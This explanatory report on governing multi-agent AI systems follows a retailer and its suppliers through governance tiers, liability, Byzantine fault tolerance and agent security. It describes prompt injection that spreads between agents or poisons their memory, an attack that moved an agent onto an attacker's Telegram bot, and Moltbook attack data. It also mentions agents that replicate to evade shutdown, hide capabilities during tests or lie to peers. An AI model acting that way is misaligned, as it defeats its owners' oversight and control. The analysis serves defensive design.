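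Concern for others can also have bad effects. Sellers' agents that cared about each other's profits would have a reason to fix prices, because the total they maximise excludes customers. Concern for the group doesn't necessarily make an agent a good enforcer either. In Baltaji and Varshney's games without payments or disclosure, Claude Haiku 5.5 groups earned 83.3 points under self-interested leaders and 65.6 under leaders told to put the group first. Those leaders may have fined too little, because every fine immediately lowers the group's earnings.

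The two sides overlap. Zhijing Jin co-authored both *CoopEval* and *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, and the latter accepts that mechanisms are necessary. The retailer can tell its own agents to consider the whole company, but for suppliers' agents it should choose rules that work even if those agents are selfish.

### Before adopting a sanction

If the retailer plans to suspend any supplier whose agent gives a false delivery date, it first needs a way to tell when a date is false. In Han's simulations of agents that followed simple rules, sanctions of any size had no effect when nobody could verify violations, while auditing 10 per cent of reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5 to 53.5 per cent. Han also tested language models, but they never misreported in 2,400 decisions, so those tests provide no evidence of how well audits deter such models.

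The retailer should then ask who decides on a suspension and what they could gain from it. A rival supplier gains from a false accusation, so its report should only trigger a check. A marketplace may be reluctant to suspend a supplier that pays it high fees. Whoever decides should not be able to accept payments from suppliers, and someone else should be able to reverse the decision.

The penalty may also cost more than it saves. In Baltaji and Varshney's game, fines benefit the group only if

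(5ρ − 1) × (extra contributions) > (total fines)

Each point of fines has to produce more than 2 extra points of contributions when ρ is 0.3, and more than 0.4 when ρ is 0.7. Similarly, if a week's suspension costs the retailer and the supplier $2,000 in lost trade and prevents three late deliveries that would have cost $500 each, it leaves them $500 worse off unless it also deters other suppliers. Compensation paid by the supplier to the retailer would avoid the lost trade, but it would give the retailer a reason to claim that deliveries were late, so payment should depend on an independent record of arrival times.

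## Who can apply and test each control

Reid and colleagues, of the Gradient Institute, sort multi-agent systems into three tiers according to the minimum governance that binds any two interacting agents. They built this framework around differences in who can impose controls on which agents. A retailer can set quotas for its own agents without asking anyone, but it needs its suppliers' consent before it can hold them to a cancellation period, and nobody can suspend a dishonest agent from the whole internet.

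Under *singular governance*, one organisation can change or stop any agent. Under *federated governance*, several organisations run their own agents but accept common rules, which they negotiate among themselves or adopt from a party such as a marketplace. In *open environments*, agents interact without a common authority, so each organisation has to verify what it can and distrust the rest.

Federated governance combines an agreement on matters such as liability and disputes with shared technical systems that provide agent identities, message formats and monitoring. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because the International Civil Aviation Organization provides a shared framework.

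The retailer's order record moves from the first tier to the second when a supplier's agent connects to it under signed terms. If the retailer allowed any agent that found the record to write to it, the record would become an open environment.

Reid and colleagues argue that an organisation's tier depends on what it decides to deploy, not on how capable its agents are. But an agent can leave its tier by accident. If a supplier's agent proposes moving a negotiation to an outside messaging service and the retailer's agent follows, the agreed terms and logs may no longer cover the conversation. The security firm Zenity Labs showed that this can happen when it used hidden instructions to make an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, accept messages from an attacker's bot over Telegram. The retailer can prevent such moves by having a program outside the agent enforce a list of permitted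 services.

### Why principals with one aim still need an agreement

The tiers describe who has authority, which doesn't determine whether interests conflict. For example, the hypothetical stock agent and cash-flow agent worked against each other inside one company, and separate companies may want the same outcome.

Banks all want to stop payment fraud, but each sees only its own part of a criminal network. Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, tested joint fraud detection with 13 of them. In one experiment, the banks used privacy technology to check suspicious accounts with each other across borders. In another, they used *federated learning*, in which each bank trains a model on its own data without sharing customer records. On ten million artificial transactions, the joint model was twice as effective at identifying known fraud as models trained on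 one bank's data.

The trial tested fraud-detection models, so it is not evidence of how well banks' agents would cooperate, but it helps show what agents with a common aim would still need. If agents took over the account checks, each would have to verify that a query came from another bank and not from a criminal trying to learn which accounts were under suspicion. The banks would need rules about what they could ask and how long they could keep the answers, because each has duties to its own customers. They would also have to test the system together, since its advantage comes from combining the banks' information.

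All this would be necessary even if every bank were honest. If a bank began using the answers to win customers from its rivals, the agreement would also need audits and penalties.

Reid and colleagues divide federated systems by who sets the rules and by whether the participants' interests diverge. Their examples include:

| | Participants agree on the rules | One party sets the rules |
|---|---|---|
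| Shared interests | Banks detect fraud together | Customers' agents use a company's service agent |
| Diverging interests | A buyer's agent negotiates with a supplier's agent under a standing agreement | Sellers' pricing agents compete in a marketplace |

The retailer would set the rules for its order record, but its interests differ from its suppliers'. It would be a party to disputes under its own rules, so suppliers might reasonably ask for an outside arbitrator before they connect.

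### Four practices across the tiers

Reid and colleagues follow oversight and three other practices through the tiers. *Attribution* establishes which agent and which principal caused an outcome. *Authorisation* ensures that each agent acts with a principal's permission. *Evaluation* establishes whether the system is fit for its purpose. The people who can carry them out change as follows:

| Practice | One organisation governs every agent | Several organisations under an agreement | No common authority |
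|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The owner logs every step | Each firm logs its own steps, and a shared system joins the logs | Firms can trace only agents whose owners have joined an identity scheme |
| Authorisation | The owner grants and withdraws all permissions | Each firm controls its own agents, and a shared system can confirm deals | Each firm controls only its own agents |
| Oversight | The owner's staff can watch and stop everything | Each firm watches its own agents, and a shared monitor looks for wider patterns | Nobody sees the whole system |
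| Evaluation | The owner tests the whole system | Participants test their agents together | Each firm tests its own agents against simulated attackers |

Attribution can fail even when one company owns every agent. The logs may be incomplete, or so long that nobody can find the decisive step. Sometimes there is no decisive step, because the harm came from many decisions that were each reasonable. Better logs can't solve this last problem, but the company can make a manager accountable for each process in advance, whatever the investigation finds.

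When several firms are involved, each company's logs cover only its own systems. Reid and colleagues suggest that each firm sign its part of the record with a cryptographic mark that only that firm can make but anyone can check. If a supplier's agent confirms 500 units and the supplier signs that entry, it cannot later claim that it reported 300. The signature does not prove that the 500 units exist, so the retailer still needs the independent stock count.

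In an open environment, nobody has the authority to give every agent an identity. Commercial platforms can identify the agents they host, but there is no comparable issuer for agents that people run on their own computers. An agent can therefore cheat one company and approach the next under a new name.

Authorisation also becomes harder to enforce. Reid and colleagues describe *rogue replication*, in which an agent copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown. An owner can limit the agent's spending and the number of copies, or use a model too weak to replicate this way. But once copies run on other people's machines, no single party can stop them all.

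Limited time, as well as limited access, restricts what people can oversee. If a manager can properly review 30 orders a day but the retailer's agents submit 90, the manager may start approving orders almost automatically. The retailer could add reviewers, slow the agents down or let a program approve small, reversible orders. Reid and colleagues recommend capping each reviewer's load and tracking how often they reject requests.

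Even an attentive manager sees only one firm's part of a shared system. If three suppliers' agents pass on the same false report of a shortage, each of the firms they deal with may see only an ordinary delay. A monitor that covers all the firms could find the common source, but only if their agreement requires them to share their data. Open environments may have no such monitor. Agents there may also develop shorthand that people cannot read, and no organisation is responsible for keeping their messages legible.

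### The spending limit that changed too late

The hypothetical server purchase shows which parties can prevent a loss between firms. Suppose the buyer cut the spending limit in its access system from $20,000 to $10,000, but its agent never rechecked the limit and closed the deal at $16,000.

The buyer could have prevented this most easily, with a program that checked the current limit just before the agent committed to the purchase. The program would have blocked the purchase because $16,000 exceeded the $10,000 limit. A rule requiring a manager to approve any purchase over $5,000 would also have worked, but it would delay many correct purchases.

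The marketplace could not see the buyer's limit, so it could not have known the agent was exceeding it. It could still have required both agents to send the terms to their principals in a fixed format before the deal became binding. A cooling-off period would have given the buyer more time to notice the price. The marketplace could also have queried the buyer's access system to check whether the agent had authority for this deal, and received only a yes or no. That would keep the limit private, but every participant's system would have to support the same kind of query.

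The seller had less ability to prevent the loss and less reason to try. Its agent had been negotiating for days with another agent that appeared to have authority, and asking for confirmation might have lost it the sale. Once the seller has shipped the servers or turned away another buyer, cancelling the deal may only move the loss from the buyer to the seller.

The buyer's check and the marketplace's check are most useful together. If buyers' programs miss 1 over-limit deal in 100, and principals catch four-fifths of the missed deals during the cooling-off period, 1 in 500 gets through. In an open environment there may be no marketplace to provide the second check or hear the dispute, so the buyer depends almost entirely on its own check.

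### Testing the whole system, then testing together

An organization that owns all the agents can test them together before giving them real work. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents and a small range of actions in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the system, and then gradually making the test more realistic. The tester should also introduce faults. For example, the retailer could switch off its warehouse agent, delay a message or supply two contradictory stock counts, and see whether the other agents stop or place a bad order.

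One successful run proves little, because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. If a harmful sequence of decisions occurs in 1 per cent of runs, a test of 50 independent runs has about a 60 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of missing it. The retailer would need about 300 runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent. The number of possible interactions also grows quickly with the number of agents. Adding three suppliers' agents to the retailer's five raises the number of pairs from 10 to 28.

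The people who oversee the agents need testing too. The retailer could hide 20 faulty orders among real ones and count how many its managers reject. If the managers catch 18 when they have plenty of time but only 9 on a normal working day, their workload probably explains some of the misses. The retailer should make sure none of the planted orders can reach a supplier.

Once suppliers' agents join, the retailer cannot copy them into its own sandbox. The agreement can require every participant to join shared tests, and the operator of the shared system can host them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* recommends using sandboxes to test several interacting agents as well as individual responses. Swift used a similar approach for its fraud models. Dave and Santhanagopalan (2024) described Swift's plan for a sandbox with synthetic data, and after the trial Swift said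 it intended to add participants before testing on real transactions.

Joint testing may be difficult among rivals because a supplier could learn how a competitor's agent bargains. The operator could reduce this risk by telling each firm only about failures that involve its own agent. If suppliers refuse to take part, the retailer can build stand-ins for their agents, perhaps by giving copies of its own agent a supplier's goals. Reid and colleagues consider tests with stand-ins less reliable because the results depend on the retailer's guesses about how the real agents work.

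#### Hostile counterparties and hidden capabilities

In an open environment, an organisation cannot test its agent in advance with every other agent it may meet. It can ask testers to play a hostile counterparty and try to make its agent reveal data or exceed its authority. Testers can also take the place of the model inside the agent and try to break out of its restrictions. This second test matters because a deceived agent may misuse any permission it has.

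These tests can establish that a weakness exists, because one example is enough, but they cannot establish that another firm's agent lacks a dangerous capability. Reid and colleagues point out that this would require exhaustive testing of an agent that may be trying to hide the capability. Suppose a supplier's agent passes 300 tests without making a threat. If those tests were representative of real trade, the retailer could be fairly confident that threats occur in fewer than about 1 per cent of deals. But if the agent can distinguish tests from real deals, the retailer can infer little about its behaviour in real deals from even 3,000 clean results.

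For this reason, Reid and colleagues advise testing whether the deployment can withstand a capable and hostile agent. The retailer might assume that a supplier's agent will lie about delivery, and test whether its independent records reveal the lie before it pays.

Test results also go out of date. A restaurant-booking agent might pass a test in a marketplace with a handful of other agents, and six months later compete with dozens for the same tables. The owner should therefore repeat the tests under current conditions, and compare the agent's behaviour with an earlier baseline to see whether the agent itself has changed.

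### Narrow agents and voluntary identity schemes

A company that deals with unknown agents can limit what its own agent may do, or it can join schemes that help agents identify and judge each other. It can limit its own agent without anyone else's cooperation. For example, Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, has an agent that helps customers choose from its products. An agent like this can give a poor recommendation, but it cannot spend the company's money unless someone gives it that power.

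Limits also cap losses even when the agent fails to detect deception. If the retailer's service agent can issue refunds of up to $50 and no more than 40 a day, false claims can cost at most $2,000 a day in refunds. However, the agent cannot handle an unusual but legitimate claim for $80. The agent's access to private data should also be limited, because a cap on refunds does not stop it from revealing a customer's address.

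Voluntary schemes are meant to let agents do more. An owner can give its agent a digital credential that other members can check. Reid and colleagues describe the technical standards for this as mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials. They compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically.

Withdrawing a credential is also hard. The server buyer only had to update one agent when it lowered that agent's limit, but an owner that cancels a credential has to notify everyone who might rely on it, and it may not know who they are. Current systems deal with this by making credentials expire quickly, which is inconvenient for agents that run for months.

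Reputation schemes depend on knowing who owns each agent, because otherwise one owner can create many agents that praise each other. Security researchers found only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, an average of about 88 agents each. An owner with 88 agents could use 87 of them to review the other favourably, and a scheme that only counted reviews would treat these as independent. A better scheme would count each owner once and ignore owners' reviews of their own agents, but it would still need proof of who owned each agent.

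Honest reviews can also mislead. Reid and colleagues cite research in which language models gave too much weight to praise when summarising reputations. Even an accurate record may not help if agents ignore it, as the models in *CoopEval* often did.

Identity checks also have drawbacks for honest users. An article in AI Frontiers warns that agent IDs could expose information about their owners, especially if a central registry holds the data. It suggests requiring ID only for certain activities, much as people need it to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. Payment networks already apply a version of this within their own systems. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks involved recognise that an agent made a purchase.

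For now, narrowing seems the safer choice for most companies because it works even if the other agent's credentials are false. A company can also join an identity scheme and use it to decide when to relax a limit. But an identity only shows who to hold responsible, so a verified agent with valuable permissions still needs spending limits and checks on its claims.

### Who should fill the gaps

Companies that deploy agents can apply and test many controls on their own, since they choose the agents' permissions, decide where to use them and pay for testing. They have less reason to do work that mainly benefits others. For example, a firm that publishes its agents' failures helps competitors avoid the same failures and may damage its own reputation. Reid and colleagues note that public databases mostly contain dramatic incidents, while the subtler failures that firms find internally go unreported.

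Operators of marketplaces and other platforms can see more than any participant and can make rules a condition of entry. Tomašev and co-authors, whose proposals Reid and colleagues summarise, suggest that operators map which agents influence which others, look for dangerous concentrations of capability, and use automatic halts like those in financial markets. These ideas suit a platform that sits between its participants, but an open environment has no such operator. For open environments, Tomašev and co-authors propose decentralised governance and "mission economies" (markets organised around public goals), but nobody has tried either at scale.

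Public bodies could help with essential shared systems that nobody owns. Reid and colleagues think a government-funded standards body may be best placed to organise agent identities, but none has taken on the task. They also see a legal obstacle to stopping a failure that spreads across several platforms. An operator that halts a shared registry may face claims from every business it interrupts, and it is unclear what legal protection it would have. Governments could settle that question even if private companies ran the registry.

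*Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a 2026 Cooperative AI Foundation memo based on a workshop with the Brookings Institution, calls for work in five areas: identifying agents, evaluating how they interact, monitoring them, reporting incidents and rewarding responsible behaviour. It mentions liability, insurance and purchasing standards as possible incentives. The foundation's follow-up seminar in September 2026, *When AI Agents Meet*, asked which actors are best placed to carry out each action, so the division of work was still under discussion.

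#### Liability for an agent's actions

Legal scholars ask who should pay when an agent causes harm. Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that penalizing the agent itself may not work, because AI agents do not value money or freedom by default. Training them to do so could make matters worse, since an agent with its own money to protect could have a conflict of interest with its principal, and one that valued its freedom might resist shutdown.

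Penalties therefore have to fall on people and companies, but several may share responsibility for one agent. One company may train the model, another may build the agent and a third may use it. Kolt opposes simply reducing a company's liability as its agent becomes more autonomous, because the company could then escape liability by failing to supervise the agent. He proposes instead to consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Relevant evidence would include whether a company had access to safety test results and could change the agent's design.

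Kolt's proposal concerns harm more than disputed purchases, but applying it to the servers gives a sensible result. The buyer could have prevented the loss with one check, so it should probably bear most of the cost. If a software supplier had knowingly sold the buyer an agent that ignored changes to its limit, that supplier should bear more of the cost.

Different parties can also meet the two parts of the test. A small firm may have been able to prevent a harm that only a large developer can afford to put right. Making the developer pay would compensate the victim but might leave the small firm with little reason to take care.

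Kolt uses the law of human agents as a guide, without claiming that it applies directly to AI. Under that law, a principal can be liable for negligently selecting, training or supervising an agent. A similar rule could make a company liable for deploying an AI agent without testing it. But liability for negligence usually extends only to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits AI agents whose behaviour is hard to predict. He also warns that holding specialised agents to a higher standard could discourage the best-resourced developers from building them.

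*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary liability with two alternatives. The first would give companies immunity in return for safeguards such as outside audits. This would reward precautions, but an audit cannot rule out a concealed capability, so the immunity might protect a company whose agent behaved well only while auditors were watching. The second would compensate victims without deciding who was at fault. That seems better suited to harm that arises from many reasonable decisions, but companies would have less reason to be careful unless riskier ones paid more into the scheme.

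Any approach based on fault needs evidence, and Srinivasan (2026) argues that without agent identities, investigators cannot connect a harmful action to the developer responsible for it. She proposes that regulators require a log of every handoff between agents, showing which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Courts could then use the logs to divide responsibility among several companies. The logs would also contain secrets, such as the highest price a buyer would pay, so firms would probably want them sealed unless there was a dispute.

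The retailer can settle some of these questions with its suppliers by contract, without new laws. The contract could require a supplier to pay for losses caused by its agent's false delivery dates, and the retailer to pay if its own agent exceeds a spending limit. It could also require both sides to keep signed logs and name the arbitrator who may open them. These terms would not bind a customer or rival who never signed them, so the retailer would still depend on public law in those cases.

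## Opening a cooperative system to untrusted agents

Suppose the retailer's five agents treat a change to the order record as final once all five have confirmed it. This is a sensible way to keep their copies of the record identical when one company owns all the agents. But a supplier's agent that joined under the same rule could block a price cut by never confirming it.

Before opening a cooperative system to outsiders, the designer should list what the system takes for granted about its members and ask how a selfish member and a hostile member could each exploit those assumptions. The designer then either replaces each exploitable assumption with a check or drops the feature that depends on it. Both kinds of member need to be considered because a selfish one stops cheating when it no longer benefits, while a hostile one may accept a loss to do damage.

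For the order record, the list might look like this:

| The design assumes | A selfish member could | A hostile member could | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages are honest | Give a false delivery date | Tell each agent something different | Signed messages and outside evidence |
| Everyone knows who the members are | Join twice to get more unloading slots | Join hundreds of times | One identity per company |
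| Shared memory is harmless | Change a promised date after missing it | Leave text that other agents obey | Entries that nobody can overwrite |
| Votes are independent | Trade votes with another supplier | Control several voters | Evidence, or one vote per company |
| Openness is useful | Read rivals' prices | Study the checks to find a gap | Access only to what each member needs |

Designers may overlook the last assumption because openness is usually considered a safeguard, but disclosure lowered earnings in the earlier games where a member could see others bribe the leader. Some features are also not worth keeping for untrusted agents. If the retailer's agents vote on which order gets scarce warehouse space, excluding suppliers from the vote is easier than making it safe with them in it.

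### Members that stop, lie or follow their own interests

Engineers have long faced a similar problem in distributed computing, where several machines keep copies of the same data and some may fail. In the mildest failure they consider, a machine stops running, but everything it sent before then was correct.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) described a much worse failure in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. A *Byzantine* member may behave in any way, including telling one colleague to attack and another to retreat. In their story, a commanding general sends an order to several lieutenants, and the commander or any lieutenant may be a traitor. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

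The term "Byzantine" describes an agent's behaviour, whatever its motive. A forecasting agent that mistakenly sent "105K" to purchasing and "10.5K" to the warehouse would count as Byzantine, and so would one that did it to cause harm.

A typical supplier falls between full reliability and arbitrary misbehaviour. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) proposed a model for such cases in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, which deals with services that several organisations run together. BAR stands for Byzantine, altruistic and rational. Byzantine members may behave arbitrarily, altruistic members follow the rules even when breaking them would benefit them, and rational members break the rules when they would gain. The researchers built a cooperative backup service that tolerates some Byzantine users and any number of rational ones.

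This approach lets a designer handle selfishness with incentives and reserve extra copies, which take more resources, for protection against malice and malfunction. But the designer has to know what the rational members want. A supplier that only wants its own orders to go through will respond to different incentives from one that would accept a loss to see a rival's delivery fail.

### Why two liars require seven copies

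Suppose n agents hold copies of the record and up to f of them may fail. Messages can be delayed by any amount, so an agent cannot tell whether a silent agent has stopped or is only slow. If it waited for more than n − f confirmations, counting its own, it might wait forever, so the system has to let it act on n − f.

The danger is that two agents act on different sets of confirmations and make contradictory changes final. Any two groups of n − f members have at least this many members in common:

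2(n − f) − n = n − 2f

If members fail only by stopping, one common member is enough, because it would never confirm both changes. So n − 2f must be at least 1, and n must be at least 2f + 1.

If failed members can lie, all f of them might be in both groups and confirm both changes. The groups then need at least f + 1 members in common, so that at least one is honest. This means n − 2f must be at least f + 1, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

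| Copies | Stopped members it can survive | Liars it can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 |

The retailer's five copies can therefore survive two stoppages but only one liar. With two liars, an agent might have to act on three confirmations. The liars could tell the purchasing agent that they have confirmed an order for 300 units and the warehouse agent that they have confirmed one for 500. Each of these agents then has three confirmations, including its own. If messages between the honest agents are late, the purchasing agent buys 300 units while the warehouse agent clears space for 500.

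With seven copies, a change needs five confirmations, and at least three of them must come from honest agents. Two contradictory changes would need six honest confirmations, but only five agents are honest and each confirms only one of the changes, so both cannot pass.

Enough copies prevent contradictory decisions, but the group may have to wait for late messages before it can decide. A designer can use fewer copies under stronger assumptions. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) requires only that most agents of each type be honest, but it depends on signed messages and a known limit on delays. Language models' response times can vary widely, so an honest agent might reply after the limit and look faulty.

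Adding suppliers' agents to the record does not necessarily provide the extra copies. If three suppliers join, the record has eight members, but it needs ten if all three might lie, so the retailer would have to run seven reliable copies itself. In general, the retailer needs 2f + 1 reliable copies to withstand f lying suppliers, or 41 copies for 20 suppliers. If it always has to run enough copies to outvote its suppliers, it might as well keep the record itself and give them no vote.

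### Tests on language-model agents

These thresholds assume that every honest member follows the procedure exactly. Ordinary programs usually do, but language models are less dependable.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of agents a simple problem. Each honest agent started with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group had 50 rounds to agree on one of these starting numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, each agent proposed a number to all the others, gave its reasons and voted on whether to stop, and the game ended when two-thirds voted to stop.

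Even with no dishonest agents, only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement. The rate fell from 46.6 per cent for groups of 4 to 33.3 per cent for groups of 16. An ordinary program could have settled any of these games in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number. Both models were small. The larger succeeded in 67.4 per cent of runs and the smaller in 15.8 per cent, so leading models would probably do better.

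When every agent was honest, instructions warning that dishonest agents might be present also lowered the larger model's success rate, from 75.4 per cent to 59.1 per cent.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four dishonest agents to groups of eight honest ones. Groups reached agreement less often, but most failures were timeouts, and the dishonest agents seldom got a group to accept an invalid result. The stopping rule may partly explain the timeouts, because a group with four dishonest agents could stop without their votes only if all eight honest agents voted to stop.

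The experiment probably understates what liars can do. Its dishonest agents followed only one strategy and could not send different messages to different peers. The liars in the order record did send different messages, and that is how they got two contradictory changes through. Still, the timeouts matter to the retailer because a supplier may gain from delay, so the system should have a default for when time runs out, such as leaving the existing order unchanged.

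#### A claim to beat the classical limit

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported a much more encouraging result in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. Groups of seven language-model agents could apparently tolerate six Byzantine members, whereas the classical limit is two.

But their experiment tested a different problem. The supposedly malicious agents were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, that made ordinary mistakes. The researchers chose ten mathematics questions and ten safety questions because strong models did well on them and weak models did badly, then measured whether the agents answered correctly. In the first round of mathematics tests, the seven agents averaged between 63 and 71 per cent correct before they exchanged any answers. Even if the one strong agent was always right, the six "malicious" ones must have been right more than half the time.

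A single capable agent can work out the answer to a mathematics question and recognise it when another agent gives it, but it cannot use that skill to find out which of two delivery dates a supplier sent to the other agents. The result is therefore evidence that strong models can resist weak models' errors, but it does not change the 3f + 1 limit.

Zheng and colleagues then designed a method that gives more weight to confident agents. The version that worked best measures confidence from a model's internal activity, which the retailer could not observe in a supplier's agent. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested the method against agents that falsely reported complete confidence. In one test, four honest copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and three of these dishonest agents answered problems from a mathematics competition. After they exchanged answers,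 a majority of the honest agents had the right answer to only 10 per cent of the problems.

#### Judging messages on arrival

Lee and colleagues propose that each agent score the messages it receives and ignore the confidence that senders report. An agent that expects at most F bad neighbours discards up to F of the answers it rates below its own, starting with the worst. It then revises its answer using the rest. With this method, the honest majority in the same test was right on 93.3 per cent of problems.

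The method contained most of the damage, but the honest agents had solved every problem correctly before they exchanged messages, so in this test they would have done better without communicating. Communication was more useful when honest agents differed in ability. On 500 mathematics problems, the weaker agents in one network improved from 43 to 60 per cent accuracy and the stronger ones from 68 to 71 per cent.

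It is also expensive. Each agent makes one model call for its first answer, then two calls per round to score its neighbours' answers and revise its own. For n agents and T rounds, the total is

n(1 + 2T)

Seven agents make 91 calls over six rounds, compared with 7 if they answer separately. The method also depends on agents recognising good answers, and an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and keep its own wrong one. All the lying agents in these tests used the same tactic, so agents with more inventive tactics might do more harm.

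Jo and Park's system limits the influence of bad scores instead. Some agents write answers, others score them, and a program combines the scores using a form of median. For example, if three honest agents score an answer 15, 16 and 17 out of 20 and two liars give it 0, the average falls to 9.6 but the median is 15. This protects the retailer only while most of the scorers are honest.

### Agreement without truth

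Even a perfect agreement procedure ensures only that honest members hold the same value. If a supplier tells all seven copies that 500 units have left the factory, the copies will agree on 500 whether or not they have.

An agent can judge whether a report is true only if it has evidence that the report's sender does not control. In Anthropic's earlier experiment with four scouts, one of which sometimes lied, the only such evidence was the other scouts' reports. Anthropic compared its models with two simple policies, one that averaged all the reports and one that stopped using a scout's reports once two other scouts had contradicted it. Newer models came closer than older ones to matching the results of an agent that knew which scout was lying, and this order held in four different scenarios.

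A retailer could easily program the second policy, but it works only while honest sources outnumber dishonest ones. Two scouts working together could contradict an honest scout and get it excluded. Making agents generally more suspicious would not solve this. Anthropic warns that it would worsen the opposite failure, in which a group ignores the one member who knows something important.

#### Copies that fail together

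The thresholds are based on the number of failures, so extra copies help only if they do not all fail at once. Suppose each of five copies has a 1 per cent chance of accepting a false entry. If the failures are independent, two or more copies accept it about once in 1,000 entries. If the copies run on one model and the same wording causes all of them to fail, all five accept it once in 100 entries. Using different models may make this less likely, but the earlier tests of shared errors showed that it does not make mistakes independent.

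#### Votes that one owner controls

A dishonest member can also create more voters. According to *Hacking Moltbook*, a 2026 report by the security firm Wiz, Moltbook, a social network for agents, had no limit on registrations, so a simple program could have created millions of accounts. Five honest copies of the order record can withstand two hostile identities but not three, and adding a third takes little effort if registration is free.

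The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* notes that an operator who creates many agents and denies owning them can fake a consensus faster than anyone can check who is behind it. Like reputation scores, counting each owner once works only with proof of ownership.

A single identity may be enough to mislead the group if the agents debate before they vote. Reid and colleagues cite research in which one persuasive adversary lowered a group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. They therefore recommend treating every unknown agent as a possible adversary, however cooperative it seems at first.

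### Instructions that spread between agents

Language models receive instructions and information as the same kind of text. An agent that reads a delivery note may therefore treat a sentence in it as a command, and attackers exploit this weakness through *prompt injection*. If the injected text also contains a command to copy it into outgoing messages, it can spread from one agent to the next. Each company along the way may notice only something slightly odd, such as a strangely worded request.

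Shared memory can delay the effect. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document that an agent reads in one session can corrupt the agent's stored notes and influence unrelated work weeks later. By then, restoring the previous night's backup would not help, because it would contain the same corrupted notes.

Moltbook gives some idea of how much hostile text an open system can attract. Simula Research Laboratory's *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026) found 506 prompt injection attacks among about 22,600 posts and comments from 72 hours of activity. A single actor made 61 per cent of the attempts that targeted software interfaces.

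For *When Agents Talk* (2026), the security company 10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from a longer period of 17 days, and judged 18.28 per cent harmful. Most of these were manipulative or abusive, though 10a Labs warns that the classifier may have overcounted manipulation. Explicitly malicious posts, such as attempts to steal login details, made up 1.48 per cent of all posts. At that rate, an agent that read 100 randomly chosen posts would have a more than 75 per cent chance of seeing at least one. 10a Labs also recorded bursts of about 5,000 posts in one minute.

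These figures count attempts, so they do not show how many agents obeyed. Some posts came from people using agents' accounts, but a malicious instruction is equally dangerous to the agent that reads it whether a person or an agent wrote it.

A filter that looks for hidden commands will miss many attacks. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) classed 31.9 per cent of the attacks it found on Moltbook as social engineering, which works by persuasion, and only 3.7 per cent as prompt injection. Text can also change after it passes a check. Wiz found that outsiders could edit Moltbook posts without logging in.

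A safer approach is to limit what an agent can do after it reads hostile text. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that rephrases outside material before other agents see it and has no power to act. The retailer could go further and have this agent fill in a form with fixed fields, which an ordinary program then checks. A deceptive message from a supplier might lead the agent to enter a wrong date, but the agent could not place an order or pass on the original wording. Reid and colleagues also recommend labelling each item with its origin and keeping the label at every later step, so that the owner can find everything a bad message affected.

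An agent that obeys a planted instruction counts as Byzantine for the thresholds, even though the retailer owns it. If the retailer's five agents all run on the same model and read suppliers' messages, one message could compromise all five.

### Converting the retailer's record

The retailer should first ask whether suppliers' agents need copies of the record at all. The agents have to confirm quantities and revise delivery dates, and they can do both through a *narrow interface*, which accepts only a few kinds of request. The conversion might then go as follows.

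1. Each supplier gets one account under its contract, however many agents it runs. The retailer has to verify the company and replace the account's credentials if someone steals them.

2. A structured form replaces free messages. A supplier's agent can confirm a quantity, propose a date or report a problem, but only for its own orders. A program rejects everything else before any of the retailer's agents reads it.

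3. The form produces a signed claim that nobody can overwrite, and a correction becomes a new claim. The record therefore shows that a supplier promised Tuesday and later changed the date to Friday. This takes more storage, and somebody has to decide which staff can see the history.

4. A program outside the agents decides whether a claim may change the record. It might accept a delay of one day automatically, send a longer one to a manager, and require a scan at the loading bay before it marks goods as delivered. Suppliers get no vote on any of this.

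5. The retailer's own agents stop requiring unanimous confirmation. If three of the five can approve a change, the record survives two stoppages but no liars. If the rule requires four, it survives one liar, but two stoppages halt it. Four is probably the better choice once outside text can reach the agents, with a manager able to make urgent changes by hand.

6. Each supplier sees only its own orders, so the suppliers can no longer check one another's entries. The retailer has to do that checking.

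7. Before connecting a real supplier, the retailer attacks the interface with a test agent that sends false dates, duplicate claims and planted instructions. It then admits one supplier for small orders, and keeps a way to close the interface and return to email.

Most of the running cost is likely to come from handling updates that don't fit the form. If suppliers send 200 updates a day and 1 in 20 doesn't fit, staff have to deal with 10, which takes an hour at six minutes each. The retailer also loses some useful suggestions from suppliers' agents, such as combining two half-empty deliveries, because the form has no field for them. The retailer could add a comment box that only a person reads, but this would create more work.

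Suppliers may object that the retailer now controls the only record and could change a delivery date to avoid paying. The retailer can address much of this concern by signing a receipt for every claim it accepts, so that the supplier can later show the receipt to an arbitrator.

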